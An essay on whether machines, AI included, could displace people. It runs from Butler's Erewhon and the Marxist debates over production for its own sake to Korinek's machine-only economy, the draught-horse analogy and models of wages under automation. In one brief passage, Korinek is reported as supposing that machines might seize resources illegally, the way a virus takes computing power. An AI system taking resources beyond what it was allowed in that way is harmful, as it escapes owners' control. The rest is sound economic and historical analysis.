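# Machines as an End in Themselves: Can People Build Powerful Machines Without Being Displaced by Them?

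## What the worry claims

People build machines because machines are useful to them. Since the nineteenth century, a number of writers have worried that this could stop being true without anyone noticing. The firms and countries with the most productive machines outgrow the others, whether or not the extra production benefits ordinary people. Even if nobody wanted this, machinery could then keep spreading after it stopped serving the public, while people lost their work and their abilities and had to compete with machines for energy and land. The worry is current again because AI systems now do parts of jobs, such as programming and reading medical images, that earlier machines did not do.

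### Butler's argument

An early and unusually complete version of the worry appeared on 13 June 1863 in the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, as a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who later became a novelist. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, Butler obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he reached the colony, and in 1862 he published a dialogue about it in the same paper. His letter the following year applied Darwin's theory to clocks and steam engines. Butler recalled in his 1901 *Preface to the Revised Edition* that he rewrote the letter twice, until it became part of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a hidden country whose people gave up advanced machinery centuries earlier. In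 the novel, an unnamed Erewhonian author makes the argument in a treatise called the "Book of the Machines", which the narrator translates.

Butler held that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, because makers copy the designs that work and drop the rest. He traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of his day. He also traced the pocket watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and thought watches might one day drive clocks extinct. Even useless features survive, like the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once a broad flat foot that kept the hot bowl off the table. Butler was alarmed by how much faster machines change than living things do. His Erewhonian author says explicitly that he fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines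 are turning into something else.

Machines depend on people to reproduce, though in 1863 people were already using machines to build other machines. Butler expected machines to go on needing people for a very long time, but he also saw that people had every reason to reduce their own part in the work. *The Machines*, the chapter that concludes the treatise, describes engines that oil themselves and the governor, a device that regulates an engine's power without human help. People keep such improvements because each one spares somebody a task, and each leaves the engine needing less attention.

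People then come to depend on the machines. Steam had allowed the population to grow, and the Erewhonian author reckons that withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the population with no additional food. So turning back becomes harder the longer people wait. Meanwhile more of them spend their working lives looking after machinery, and in Butler's letter people end up being to machines what horses and dogs now are to people, in good health but without any say. Butler did not expect much resistance. Most people, in the view that the Erewhonian author reports with disgust, will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price, and "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches".

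None of these steps needs a machine that thinks or wishes anybody harm. Butler obscured this point himself. In the treatise he discusses at length whether machines might become conscious, and in the letter he imagines future machines of perfect serenity. The argument depends on neither, because makers and buyers do the selecting and ordinary material interest drives the other steps. The treatise gives the example of a steam train driver, who can stop the engine whenever he pleases but stops only where other people have told him to, because his food and warmth depend on it.

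Butler's argument has two weak points. The first is that if usefulness to people decides which machines survive, one would expect machines to stay useful to people, as sheepdogs have. Butler needs to show that a machine can suit its buyer without being good for people in general, and he never quite does. His passage about cheap food and clothing comes close, because each buyer gets a bargain but nobody chooses the combined effect. The second weak point is the claim that machines will treat people kindly. The Erewhonian author reports the view that man need not worry about his happiness "so long as he continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". This is a large condition, which Butler, in his letter, treats as safe for the foreseeable future. A reader who doubts it will reach a much darker conclusion from the same premises.

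### The reply, and what the Erewhonians did

Only one Erewhonian made a serious attempt to answer the treatise. He argued that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the digger's forearm, a man's memory "goes in his pocketbook", and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. If a machine is part of its user, it can no more supersede him than his arm can. Butler apparently also developed this argument separately. The *Preface* mentions a second article for the *Press*, which treated machines "from a different point of view" and became the basis of a few pages of the novel.

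The reply is convincing for tools that a person owns and directs. It is much less convincing for the railway, because a passenger can use the foot only while he can pay the fare. The rival author partly recognizes this. He classifies people by their horsepower and finds that only millionaires have the full set of limbs, which he takes as a reason to admire them. By the same reasoning, someone whose work nobody would pay for would lose most of his limbs. The rival author also concedes that machines might make life so easy that people of poor physique survived and passed it on, until the human body became "purely rudimentary". His claim about heredity is the eugenics of the period, but the simpler idea that people lose capacities they stop using does not depend on it.

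The Erewhonians sided with the attack on machines. In his letter of 1863, Butler had called for the destruction of every machine and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. The Erewhonian author asks only for the destruction of improvements made in the last three hundred years. The parties then argued for several years over a mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, and settled on a cutoff of 271 years, which was just long enough to include it. Civil wars followed and nearly ruined the country. When the narrator arrives long afterwards with a watch, he has committed an offence, but the locals reassure him that nobody breaks this law any more and that the watch will suit the capital's collection.

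Gillott (2011) points out in *Death by Mangle* that poor people in Victorian England took in laundry and worked a mangle to stay out of the workhouse, so the Erewhonian cut-off would have taken away their living. Gillott reads the mangle as a serious comment on the Poor Law, while granting that the targets of Butler's satire are hard to identify. Whatever Butler meant, a rule that sorts machines by date of invention takes no account of what each machine does for the people who use it.

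### Ellul and Winner

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, left out the biology and wrote about "technique". *The End of Technicized Work* (Gill, 2024) takes from him a definition of technique as the totality of rational methods that aim at absolute efficiency in every field, which includes office organisation and propaganda as well as machinery. In *The Technological Society* (1954, in English 1964), Ellul claimed that technique grows by a logic of its own. New techniques come from combining old ones, so the more there are, the more combinations become possible. Each one also creates problems that require another. The kitchen waste-disposal unit, for example, makes housework easier but pollutes rivers. Bacteria need a great deal of oxygen to break the waste down, so somebody must find a way to oxygenate the rivers. Ellul expected people to end up as "a recording device" that notes the effects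 of techniques on one another. A town could instead forbid the disposal units, but his account leaves little room for such decisions. He offers no way to measure how much room there is; he called his own view extreme and deliberately kept figures and statistics in the background. Some of his history also counts against the thesis. He explains the workers' conversion to machinery between 1850 and 1914 partly by benefits such as shorter working days and better medicine, which sounds like people choosing technology for their own reasons.

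The American political theorist Langdon Winner was more interested in what happens to people's aims. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he used the term "reverse adaptation" for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He thought that large technical systems often shape the goals they were meant to serve, so that a wish to get about becomes a wish for a car, and then a need for the whole network of roads that cars require. His best example is the American college entrance test. A computer could score only pencil marks on a sheet, so the test left out writing, and pupils spent much of their last school year practising what it did measure. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools would not value writing unless the test required it. Winner extended the idea to whole industries, which protect their own operation by controlling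 their markets and influencing the politicians who are supposed to regulate them. He did not think that the car drives itself, and he accepted that market demand shapes which inventions people make. He claimed that a system's operating needs can also influence what people want, and are sometimes the strongest influence. The testing example supports that claim, but it hardly shows that people cannot reverse the process, since a testing board can put an essay back into the exam.

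### Three separate claims

Butler, Ellul and Winner all combine several claims. Three are worth separating, because evidence for one often doesn't support another.

One claim is that output may stop serving people. In the extreme case, production becomes an end in itself, and its output goes mainly into more production rather than into anything people want, as when coal is used to smelt iron and the iron is made into machinery for digging coal. People who fear this sometimes say that machines would "consume" us, which could mean two things. Machines, or the firms that own them, might outbid people for energy, land and materials, so that people can no longer afford enough of what they need. Or people might arrange their lives around what the machines require, as Butler's attendants do and as Winner's pupils do when they practise for the test. Somebody who cannot afford electricity may have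 no contact with the machines that use it, while somebody who tends machines all day may be comfortable and well paid. Evidence about prices therefore bears on the first meaning, and evidence about how people spend their time bears on the second. Reverse adaptation, in which people's wants shift to fit whatever the system produces, makes both harder to test, because people may sincerely report that the system serves them even though they would once have thought the same output pointless.

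Another claim is that people may lose paid work and influence. Displacement is the loss of paid work or a social role because a machine does the task more cheaply or better. Economists call a machine a substitute if it lowers demand for a person's work and a complement if it raises that demand, and the same machine can be a substitute for one worker and a complement for another. Gill cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argued that earlier technological change complemented more-skilled workers and substituted for less-skilled ones. Brynjolfsson thinks AI may narrow the gap by giving novices know-how that used to take years to acquire. Lower prices can also increase demand for work. Brynjolfsson says he would get his sore shoulder scanned if scans were cheap, as would millions of other people. Enough extra scans could leave radiology departments with more work in total, even if each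 scan took less work.

The usual summary measure is the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work. It can fall even when wages rise. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, workers' total income rises from 60 to 100. People could also lose influence while keeping an income from the state or from shares after nobody needed their work. Some AI researchers use the term gradual disempowerment for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover.

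The remaining claim concerns ability. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself, like the Erewhonian with his memory in his pocketbook. It is a habit that may do no harm. Deskilling is the loss of an ability that a person or a trade once had, because a machine now exercises it. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability at all, because a machine did the work through which people learn it. Researchers can detect either by measuring unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task once the machine's help is gone. For deskilling, they can compare the same person before and after. Never-skilling is harder to detect because a beginner has no earlier level to compare against, so researchers have to find a group that learned without the machine. Even a well-measured loss may not matter much, as with the ability to cut a quill pen,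 which hardly anyone now has or needs.

Satellite navigation is an everyday example of how each of the three claims can hold without the others. Gill remarks that it gets people where they want to go and weakens their own sense of where they are. He gives no measurements, but suppose he is right about an office worker who follows the screen on every trip, and that after some years she cannot cross her own town without it. She has lost an ability, but her job does not depend on it and the device still takes her where she wants to go. A taxi driver who spent years learning the streets still knows them as well as ever, but his earnings fall because any newcomer with a screen can now compete for his passengers, who still get the journeys they want. An example of output that serves nobody has to be odder, such as an imaginary mapping company whose cars burn most of their fuel collecting data that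 is useful only for routing those same cars. Its drivers have steady jobs and know the roads well, but their work helps hardly anyone travel.

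## An economy that makes machines to make more machines

The imaginary mapping company would probably go bankrupt, because it has to buy fuel and has almost nothing to sell. A group of firms could avoid this if each made what the others needed. For instance, a coal mine and an ironworks could trade with each other and both grow without selling anything to households.

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire best known for his work on economic crises, thought a whole capitalist economy could run this way. He developed the idea in a study of commercial crises in England (1901) and in *Theoretical Foundations of Marxism* (1905). He started from numerical tables in which Karl Marx had divided the economy into two departments, one making producer goods, such as coal and machinery, and the other making consumer goods, such as bread and shirts. Each department buys from the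 other, and the tables give the proportions in which both can grow year after year with nothing left unsold.

Tugan-Baranovsky noticed that the tables don't fix how much output has to reach consumers. When a machine replaces a worker, the worker's household buys less food, but somebody has to build the machine and supply it with fuel and lubricating oil. Total demand can therefore hold up, or even grow, while people consume less. He took this to its limit in a passage quoted at length in Bukharin's *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925). Suppose machines replace every worker except one, who keeps all the machinery going. The machinery produces more machines along with whatever the capitalists want to consume. If the capitalists would rather accumulate, they can consume less too. The economy then uses coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky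 admitted that this might sound like utter nonsense, but he insisted that it was true.

He had much less evidence. As Luxemburg points out in *The Accumulation of Capital*, he relied on a single trend, that industries making producer goods were growing faster than those making consumer goods. He saw it in the rise of mining and in British exports, where consumer goods made up a shrinking share. He concluded that human consumption was becoming a minor matter in capitalist production.

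### The Marxist replies

Karl Kautsky, a leading theorist of German socialism, called this an illusion that came from looking only at the old industrial countries. A peasant household once grew its own flax and made its own linen. By Kautsky's time, hundreds of firms might help make a single shirt, including those that made the rails and steam engines that carried the raw cotton to port. More and more firms sell to other firms as a result, but the whole chain still exists to make shirts. The old industrial countries specialise in the early stages of production. Someone who looks only at Britain sees machinery output grow faster than consumption, because many of the people who will wear the shirts live elsewhere.

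This explains away the British export figures, but it also implies that the trend should disappear for the world as a whole. Luxemburg, a Marxist who disagreed with Tugan-Baranovsky about nearly everything else, thought it would not. She considered it beyond dispute that producer goods grew faster wherever technology was advancing, in old industrial countries or new ones, though she gave no figures when she made this claim.

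Her own explanation was productivity. With better equipment, workers need less time to turn a given quantity of materials into finished goods, so a larger part of society's working time goes into making the equipment and materials. She expected this shift to happen even faster in a socialist economy. Suppose a machine takes 80 hours of labour to build and saves 100 hours of work, for which an employer pays wages worth only 60 hours. The employer will not buy the machine because the wages cost less, but a society that wanted to save labour would build it. An economy run entirely for its consumers would therefore devote more of its working day to producer goods than one run for profit.

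Luxemburg's reply shows that Tugan-Baranovsky's evidence, a rising share of producer goods, doesn't prove that an economy is producing for its own sake. The share could also rise in a society that is equipping itself to supply people better, and one can only tell the two apart by checking whether more consumer goods eventually come out. She was less successful against the loop of machines making machines, where she ridiculed his tables as an exercise that could go on for as long as the ink and paper lasted. This is a fair objection to offering arithmetic as proof of what capitalism actually does, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong.

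Nikolai Bukharin, a Bolshevik leader and economist, criticized the idea of an economy that makes machines only to make more machines, arguing that machines are always machines for something. If coal and iron also go to textile mills, breweries and railways, then producing more of them will eventually lead to far more cloth and beer, and the economy will crash if nobody can buy them. If coal and iron are used only to produce more coal and iron, the last worker's labour has no more economic importance than if his bosses made him "spit at the ceiling all day long".

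The first half of Bukharin's objection is a good argument against Tugan-Baranovsky's account of the capitalism of his day, which plainly included mills and breweries. The second half is a judgement about what the loop is worth. A pointless loop can still keep running, and Bukharin removed the main reason for thinking that this one would break down. Marxists expected capitalism to suffer crises in which firms made too much of everything at once. Bukharin conceded that this could not happen in a closed circle of coal and iron, because too much iron simply means too little coal. The loop would therefore be pointless, but it would avoid the general gluts that afflict an economy with consumers.

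Tugan-Baranovsky accepted the theory that coal has value only because people eventually make useful goods with it, so Bukharin also asked how coal could have any value if those goods never appeared. This is a good question for anyone who holds that theory, but the mine and the ironworks could still agree on a price in tons of coal per ton of iron, because neither could operate without the other.

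In a 1967 essay, reprinted in the *Collected Works of Michal Kalecki, Volume II* (1991), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki identified a more serious gap in Tugan-Baranovsky's argument, which never explained why owners would go on investing enough. Kalecki saw nothing absurd in producing coal and steel for the sake of more coal and steel, since capitalists would do it if it were profitable. In his example, 3% of the capital stock wears out each year and the stock grows by 4%, so owners have to invest 7% of it. If they become more cautious and invest 6%, orders for machinery fall by a seventh. Workers lose their jobs and buy less, factories stand partly idle, and the owners become more cautious still. Nothing in the system brings the old growth rate back, so Kalecki thought that growth needed a steady push from outside, such as new inventions.

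### Alexander's two companies

A firm that automatically spent everything it earned on expansion would never become cautious. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an economy of such firms in his Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?*. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and each replacement is profitable. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the company makes its batteries for trucks that carry raw materials, and the story no longer includes anyone who wants anything.

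Alexander reduces the idea to two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, which it sells for money or for cheap steel. The other uses mining robots to produce steel, which it sells for money or for cheap robots. They could supply each other forever, filling the universe with steel and robots whether or not anybody wanted either.

He then gives a counterargument. People existed before companies, so the first companies must have sold to people. The next companies sold to those companies, and so on. Nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop, so nobody will build one on purpose. Ownership works similarly. Even if companies own companies that own other companies, people put up the original money. He suggests that people should therefore always be the final shareholders, though he says he isn't sure.

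The historical half of this argument is weaker than it looks because it explains how a firm begins but not much about what it does later. Alexander's own battery company started out serving families and ended up serving trucks. Ownership is the better safeguard, but he describes an exception, a ride-hailing program that could keep a small part of each fare to pay for its computing power. It would serve drivers and passengers without needing an owner.

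Alexander also lists ways his objection could fail. One is by accident, and he mentions two pricing programs that got into a loop and raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than 20 million dollars. But raising a price on a web page costs nothing. The steel and robot companies would need ore, land and electricity every year, and the owners of those would want something in return.

Another is drift. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from the nearest consumer, and each layer serves the next slightly badly, the mine may end up doing something no consumer would ask for. Alexander's example is a plan to put floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit price differences a fraction of a second sooner. Butler needed an example like this but never quite gave one. The platform benefits the trader who rents it, but much of his gain comes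 from slower traders, so the public may get very little for the money.

Finally, people might deliberately create organisations with aims of their own, such as an automated charity that funds research in mathematics for ever. Alexander thinks this would matter little, since a charity with 0.1% of the money has 0.1% of the influence, but this assumes that the charity's share of the money stays constant.

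### Korinek's economy without people

Alexander said he could not tell whether a whole economy could form a closed loop. The economist Anton Korinek studied the question formally. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) describes both people and machines as entities that absorb resources and contribute to production, whereas textbooks treat people as consumers who supply labour and machines as objects in which firms invest. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, but he regards the economic function as the same. A machine needn't be conscious for this to hold. The number of machines grows if the resources going into building and repairing them more than make up for wear, just as a population grows if people have more than enough to live on.

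Production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. In the simplest version of the model,

output = T^α × (aH + bM)^(1−α)

where H is the number of people, M the number of machines, a and b the amount of work that each does, T the fixed amount of land, and α a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more land matters. Human and machine work simply add up, so a machine can replace a person at any task. Each additional worker, human or machine, also adds less than the one before, because they all share the same land.

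Suppose each person needs p units of output to live, each machine needs q units of upkeep, and T is 1. An economy of people alone settles at the population where output just covers their needs, so that pH = (aH)^(1−α). Adding one machine at that point would raise output by (1−α)bp/a. This exceeds the machine's upkeep only if (1−α)b/q is greater than a/p, so a machine has to do a good deal more work per unit of upkeep than a person does. Machines that don't meet this condition only compete with people for resources, while those that do allow more people to live, provided that people receive everything the machines produce beyond their upkeep.

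The same equation covers an economy with no people. When H is zero, the number of machines settles where qM = (bM)^(1−α), which always has a solution with more than zero machines. All the output goes into keeping the machines running. Korinek therefore rejects the belief that an economy needs people to provide demand, and in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) he concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". Tugan-Baranovsky reached the same conclusion for an economy with one worker left.

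The result depends heavily on the assumption that machines can do everything. If even one essential task required a person, an economy without people would produce nothing. Korinek has shown that a lack of human customers would not stop an economy in which machines produce, maintain and buy everything. Whether anyone can build such machines is an engineering question.

Machines would also have to acquire the resources. Korinek thinks they could do so legally, if somebody first gave them property and they then accumulated it faster than people because they were more productive or more patient. They could also do so illegally, as a computer virus does when it uses somebody else's computing power.

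His main worry is about what follows if machines keep improving. In the long run both the number of people and the amount that an extra person's work produces, and with it the wage, fall towards zero. Korinek gives three exceptions, any one of which is enough:

- People own everything, including the machines, which get only their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into what people consume.
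- Human labour remains essential for something that machines cannot do without.

Korinek suspected in 2018 that the process might already have begun, citing expensive land in Silicon Valley, well-paid programmers and a falling labour share. These fit his model, but they also fit an ordinary boom in an industry that sells software to people. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019) is more informative because it attempts a measurement. It divides American spending in the second quarter of 2018 into consumption, which people absorbed (68% of GDP), and investment, which machines absorbed (18%). Most of the rest was government spending, which Korinek counted as shared. He warned that the 18% severely understates the machines' part, because firms record much of their technology spending as a running cost rather than as investment. But investment in the national accounts also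 includes new houses, which people live in. Unless his correction is enormous, the United States was a long way from production as an end in itself, though the figures are older than the data-centre boom of 2026.

### Illustration: two owners

Alexander's charity, with its 0.1% of the money, becomes more interesting once one asks what it does with its income. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that machines do all the work, that land and energy are plentiful, and that nobody can take anybody else's machines by force. In a year each machine makes 0.30 of a new machine, or consumer goods that are equally hard to make, and 10% of machines wear out. The speed at which an owner's stock grows then depends only on the reinvestment share, the part of output that goes into more machines and not to people:

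growth = 0.30 × reinvestment share − 0.10

Kalecki uses an equation of the same form, in which investment must first replace what has worn out. Economists call such an economy, where output is strictly proportional to capital, an AK model. The economy in *AGI Scenarios* becomes close to an AK model once machines can fully replace workers at the margin.

An owner who reinvests everything increases their stock of machines by 20% a year, while one who reinvests 60% and consumes the rest increases theirs by 8%. If the first owner starts with one machine in every hundred and the second with the other 99, the ratio of the second's stock to the first's starts at 99 and shrinks by a tenth each year, since 1.08/1.20 = 0.9. The two stocks are equal when 0.9^t = 1/99, which takes about 44 years.

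| Year | First owner's share of all machines | Second owner's yearly consumption (year 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 20 | 8% | 4.7 |
| 44 | 51% | 30 |
| 60 | 85% | 101 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 2,200 |

By year 100 the second owner's share has fallen from nearly everything to almost nothing, but she consumes 2,200 times as much as she did at the start. Her loss is entirely relative, though whether it would reduce her political influence is a separate question. The two owners' combined reinvestment share rises from about 60% to 80% in year 44 and then approaches 100%. The economy as a whole becomes almost exactly what Tugan-Baranovsky described, even though its only consumer is better off than ever.

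One owner in a hundred who never stops reinvesting is enough to cause all this, without an accident or a majority that wants growth for its own sake. It would be odd for a person to consume nothing for a century, but a fund's charter could require it, and a government might come close in an arms race.

Real machines might multiply much faster than the ones in the example. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using a method of John von Neumann's and the American government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He concluded that its physical output could double roughly every year, compared with nearly four years for the first owner in the example. If the economy reinvested only half its output, both the output and the flow of goods to people would double every 20 months. Making the robots and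 chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result. Giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to closer to two years.

Binder has in effect replaced Tugan-Baranovsky's coal and iron with 402 industries and found that they can still supply one another. But like Korinek, he assumes that machines can do all the work, though he says present AI systems are not close to this. He also allows for something like the last worker. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

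He also offers a motive for the investment that Kalecki found unexplained. He expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. But the second owner in the example does not need to keep up, because she can ignore her rival forever and still get 8% richer each year. Competition forces her to reinvest only when her size relative to her rival matters, as in a war or an auction for something scarce.

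Suppose both owners need land, which is limited and rented at auction every year. If each bids the same fraction of output and their growth rates don't change, the land is divided in proportion to output. The second owner gets 99% of it at first, 49% in year 44 and 15% in year 60. If her house and the fields that feed her take up a tenth of the land, she no longer has enough after about 65 years, however many machines she owns. She could hold out longer by bidding a larger share of her output, but not indefinitely, because her rival's output grows faster than hers. She is then worse off in absolute terms, at least until somebody finds a way to grow her food on less land.

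The result would be different if she owned the land. Her rival's rising bids would be her income, and she could refuse to rent out the part she lived on. This is a small-scale case of Korinek's first exception, and it explains one of the policies he lists, a "human reservation" of restricted property rights set aside for people. He also suggests steering technical progress and paying everybody a regular subsistence income. A fixed money income would not protect the second owner for long, because the price of land would rise with her rival's output. The income would have to rise as fast as her cost of living.

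## Draught horses and human workers

The two owners in that example live off their machines, but most people live mainly off their work. So did draught horses, which were fed because people needed them to pull things. Engines later did the pulling more cheaply, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by nearly nine-tenths in about forty years.

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak number of horses and mules on farms at 26.7 million, in 1918. By 1960 there were fewer than 3 million. The number of horses in towns and mines fell sooner, from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026) show that farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1954, by which time tractors outnumbered horses and mules.

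The change took decades because early tractors could do only some of a horse's work. They could plough and harrow, but they were too big and clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The Farmall, which came out in 1924, could work between the rows, and from 1932 rubber tyres made tractors better at hauling. Even so, 53% of farms in 1940 had horses or mules and no tractor, while fewer than 5% had a tractor and no animals. By 1954 the figures were 17% and 38%.

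Much of the decline in farm horses and mules must have come from farmers breeding too few foals to replace the animals that died. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, quotes Olmstead and Rhode's finding that inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, though the share later rose to nearly half. Horses have since become more common again. A government survey counted 5.3 million in 1999, almost all of them for recreation. Most of the jobs that remain, such as racing and giving pony rides, require an actual horse.

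### Leontief's comparison

Wassily Leontief, an American economist who won the Nobel prize in 1973, thought that machines might replace human workers as they had replaced draught horses. He made the argument in a 1983 chapter, reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015). Steam and electricity had replaced human muscle, but people still had to control the machinery, so their minds became more valuable and wages rose for two centuries. Computers were now taking over mental work too. Leontief believed that a machine could in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions. Lower pay would only delay this, because machines keep improving and people, like horses, need a certain amount to live on. Smaller rations of oats might likewise have delayed the switch from horses to tractors, but not prevented it.

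Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also noted that if one divides each year's harvest by the number of horses left on farms, the horses seem to become more and more productive until none are left. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't show that workers are becoming harder to replace.

Leontief's timing was poor. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, but *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that it has generally been far lower since then. Median real wages hardly rose above their 1979 level, but they did not fall. This is evidence against his expectations for the computers of his day, but weaker evidence about machines that can do much more.

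Leontief made one of several replies to the comparison. He wrote that "human beings are not horses", because people can reason and vote. If horses had been able to vote, he joked, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. He wanted people to vote for shorter working hours and an income that did not depend entirely on wages. His reply depends on governments still answering to voters whose work they no longer need.

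People can also own property. Between 1880 and 1920, more than a quarter of the cropland that Americans harvested fed horses and mules, but farmers owned the land. As tractors spread, farmers used it to grow food and fibre for people instead, and the area feeding horses and mules fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. If the horses had owned the land, they could have continued to live off it. A person who owns enough land or shares can likewise live off them without working, but somebody with nothing to sell except work is in much the same position as the horses.

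Another reply is that workers are also customers, so firms that replaced everyone would have nobody to sell to. Horses were also a source of demand, because farmers grew oats to feed them. Olmstead and Rhode think that the land tractors freed from growing feed almost certainly pushed down farm prices and contributed to the farm troubles of the 1920s and 1930s. That harm didn't save the horses, because a farmer who kept a horse to support the price of oats would have paid all of its costs himself and shared the benefit with every other grower. An employer who kept workers to support demand would face the same problem, and Korinek's machine-only economy shows that production could eventually continue without human customers.

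The best reply is that people can learn new work. A horse can pull and carry but not much else, whereas a farmhand can become an electrician. Leontief accepted that many people would retrain but rightly denied that there must always be another job for them. Retraining helps only if there is still some task at which a person is worth employing.

### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

Economists often argue that there must be such a task because of comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at, even if somebody else is better at everything. The essay on horse employment gives an example. A horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles (five tons for one mile, or one ton for five miles). A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up ten ton-miles of hauling for each acre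 it ploughs, while the horse gives up only five. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plough should therefore have the horse plough one acre, which frees the tractor to haul an extra ten ton-miles.

Comparative advantage implies only that the horse adds to the farm's output. If the ten ton-miles it hauls in a day earn less than its feed and stabling cost, the farmer is better off without it. Trade with a person may likewise be profitable, but at a wage too low to live on.

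Cheaper goods could help workers. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it, but horses still needed stables, vets and the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite government estimates that American farmers spent 760 million fewer hours a year looking after draught animals in 1944 than around 1920. The essay's author, replying to readers, agreed that the comparison is weaker if AI makes nearly everything cheaper, since a low wage might then buy a decent life. Much would depend on the price of things that machines can't make more of, such as land for housing.

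The price of machines sets a ceiling on wages. Suppose a machine costs $2 an hour and does as much of some task in that hour as a person does in four. An employer will then pay a person at most $2 ÷ 4 = $0.50 an hour for it. If she needs $10 an hour to live, the job still exists but doesn't pay enough to support her. She would do better at a task the machine does slowly. If an hour of machine time replaces only a tenth of an hour of her work looking after small children, the ceiling there is $20. Comparative advantage is most helpful in cases like this, but many other people will look for the same work, and competition among them can push the wage well below the ceiling.

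A shortage of machines raises the ceiling on a person's wage. Suppose drug companies want more machines than anyone can supply and bid their price up to $100 an hour. Our first employer now has to pay $100 for a machine hour too, so he will pay a person up to $25 for an hour of the same task. Each hour she works frees a quarter of an hour of machine time that somebody else wants badly, even though she is no better at the task than before. Once manufacturers build enough machines to bring the price back to $2, her ceiling returns to $0.50.

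### Korinek and Suh: will the hard tasks run out?

As machines improve, the economy is limited by the tasks that are still hard for them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into small, unchanging tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine needs for each. Adding up figures ranks very low, while walking over uneven ground ranks much higher, even though most people find it easier. As computers improve, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking, while people can still do every task. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage of one limits the value of the others.

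Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of machinery and L the amount of human labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of work. If people do only what machines can't, human work is scarcer than machine work, and better paid, as long as

K/Φ > L/(1 − Φ).

The left side is the work available for each automated task, and the right side is the work available for each human one. If K = 10, L = 1 and machines can do half the tasks, the two sides are 20 and 2, so people are very scarce in the tasks that only they can do. When machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, both sides are 11. Beyond that share, some people have to take tasks that machines also do, and everyone earns only what a machine earns for the same work.

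In Korinek and Suh's example with these quantities and tasks that depend strongly on one another, wages rise until machines can do a little over four fifths of the tasks. Wages then fall by about 85%, back to where they were before machines could do any of the tasks. So workers could learn very little about how the process ends from seeing their wages rise during most of it.

More machinery can keep wages up, because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough very hard ones remain, wages can rise forever. Wages collapse if the hard tasks thin out too quickly, even if they never run out. If there is a hardest task, machines can eventually do it, and wages collapse no matter how much people save.

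The outcome therefore depends on how many very hard tasks there are, and Korinek and Suh assume the answer in each scenario. One reason they give to expect a limit is that a human brain has finite computing power. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judges and priests, and enough of these jobs could keep wages rising. Even a collapse in wages might be temporary. In one of their simulations, wages crash when AI automates many tasks at once, then recover as the stock of machinery catches up.

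### Restrepo: what if computers can do everything?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that machines do reach the hardest task. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic. In his model, computers can eventually do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and food is bottleneck work, while hospitality, the arts and, he thinks, perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

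All bottleneck work ends up automated, although comparative advantage might seem to leave some of it to people. Suppose computers did half the essential tasks and people did the rest. Only the computers' half would grow each year, so the economy would soon have too little of the human half and would do better to move some computing power into it. After that, people are useful but no longer necessary, and output grows as fast as computing power. It grows faster still if computers also do scientific research.

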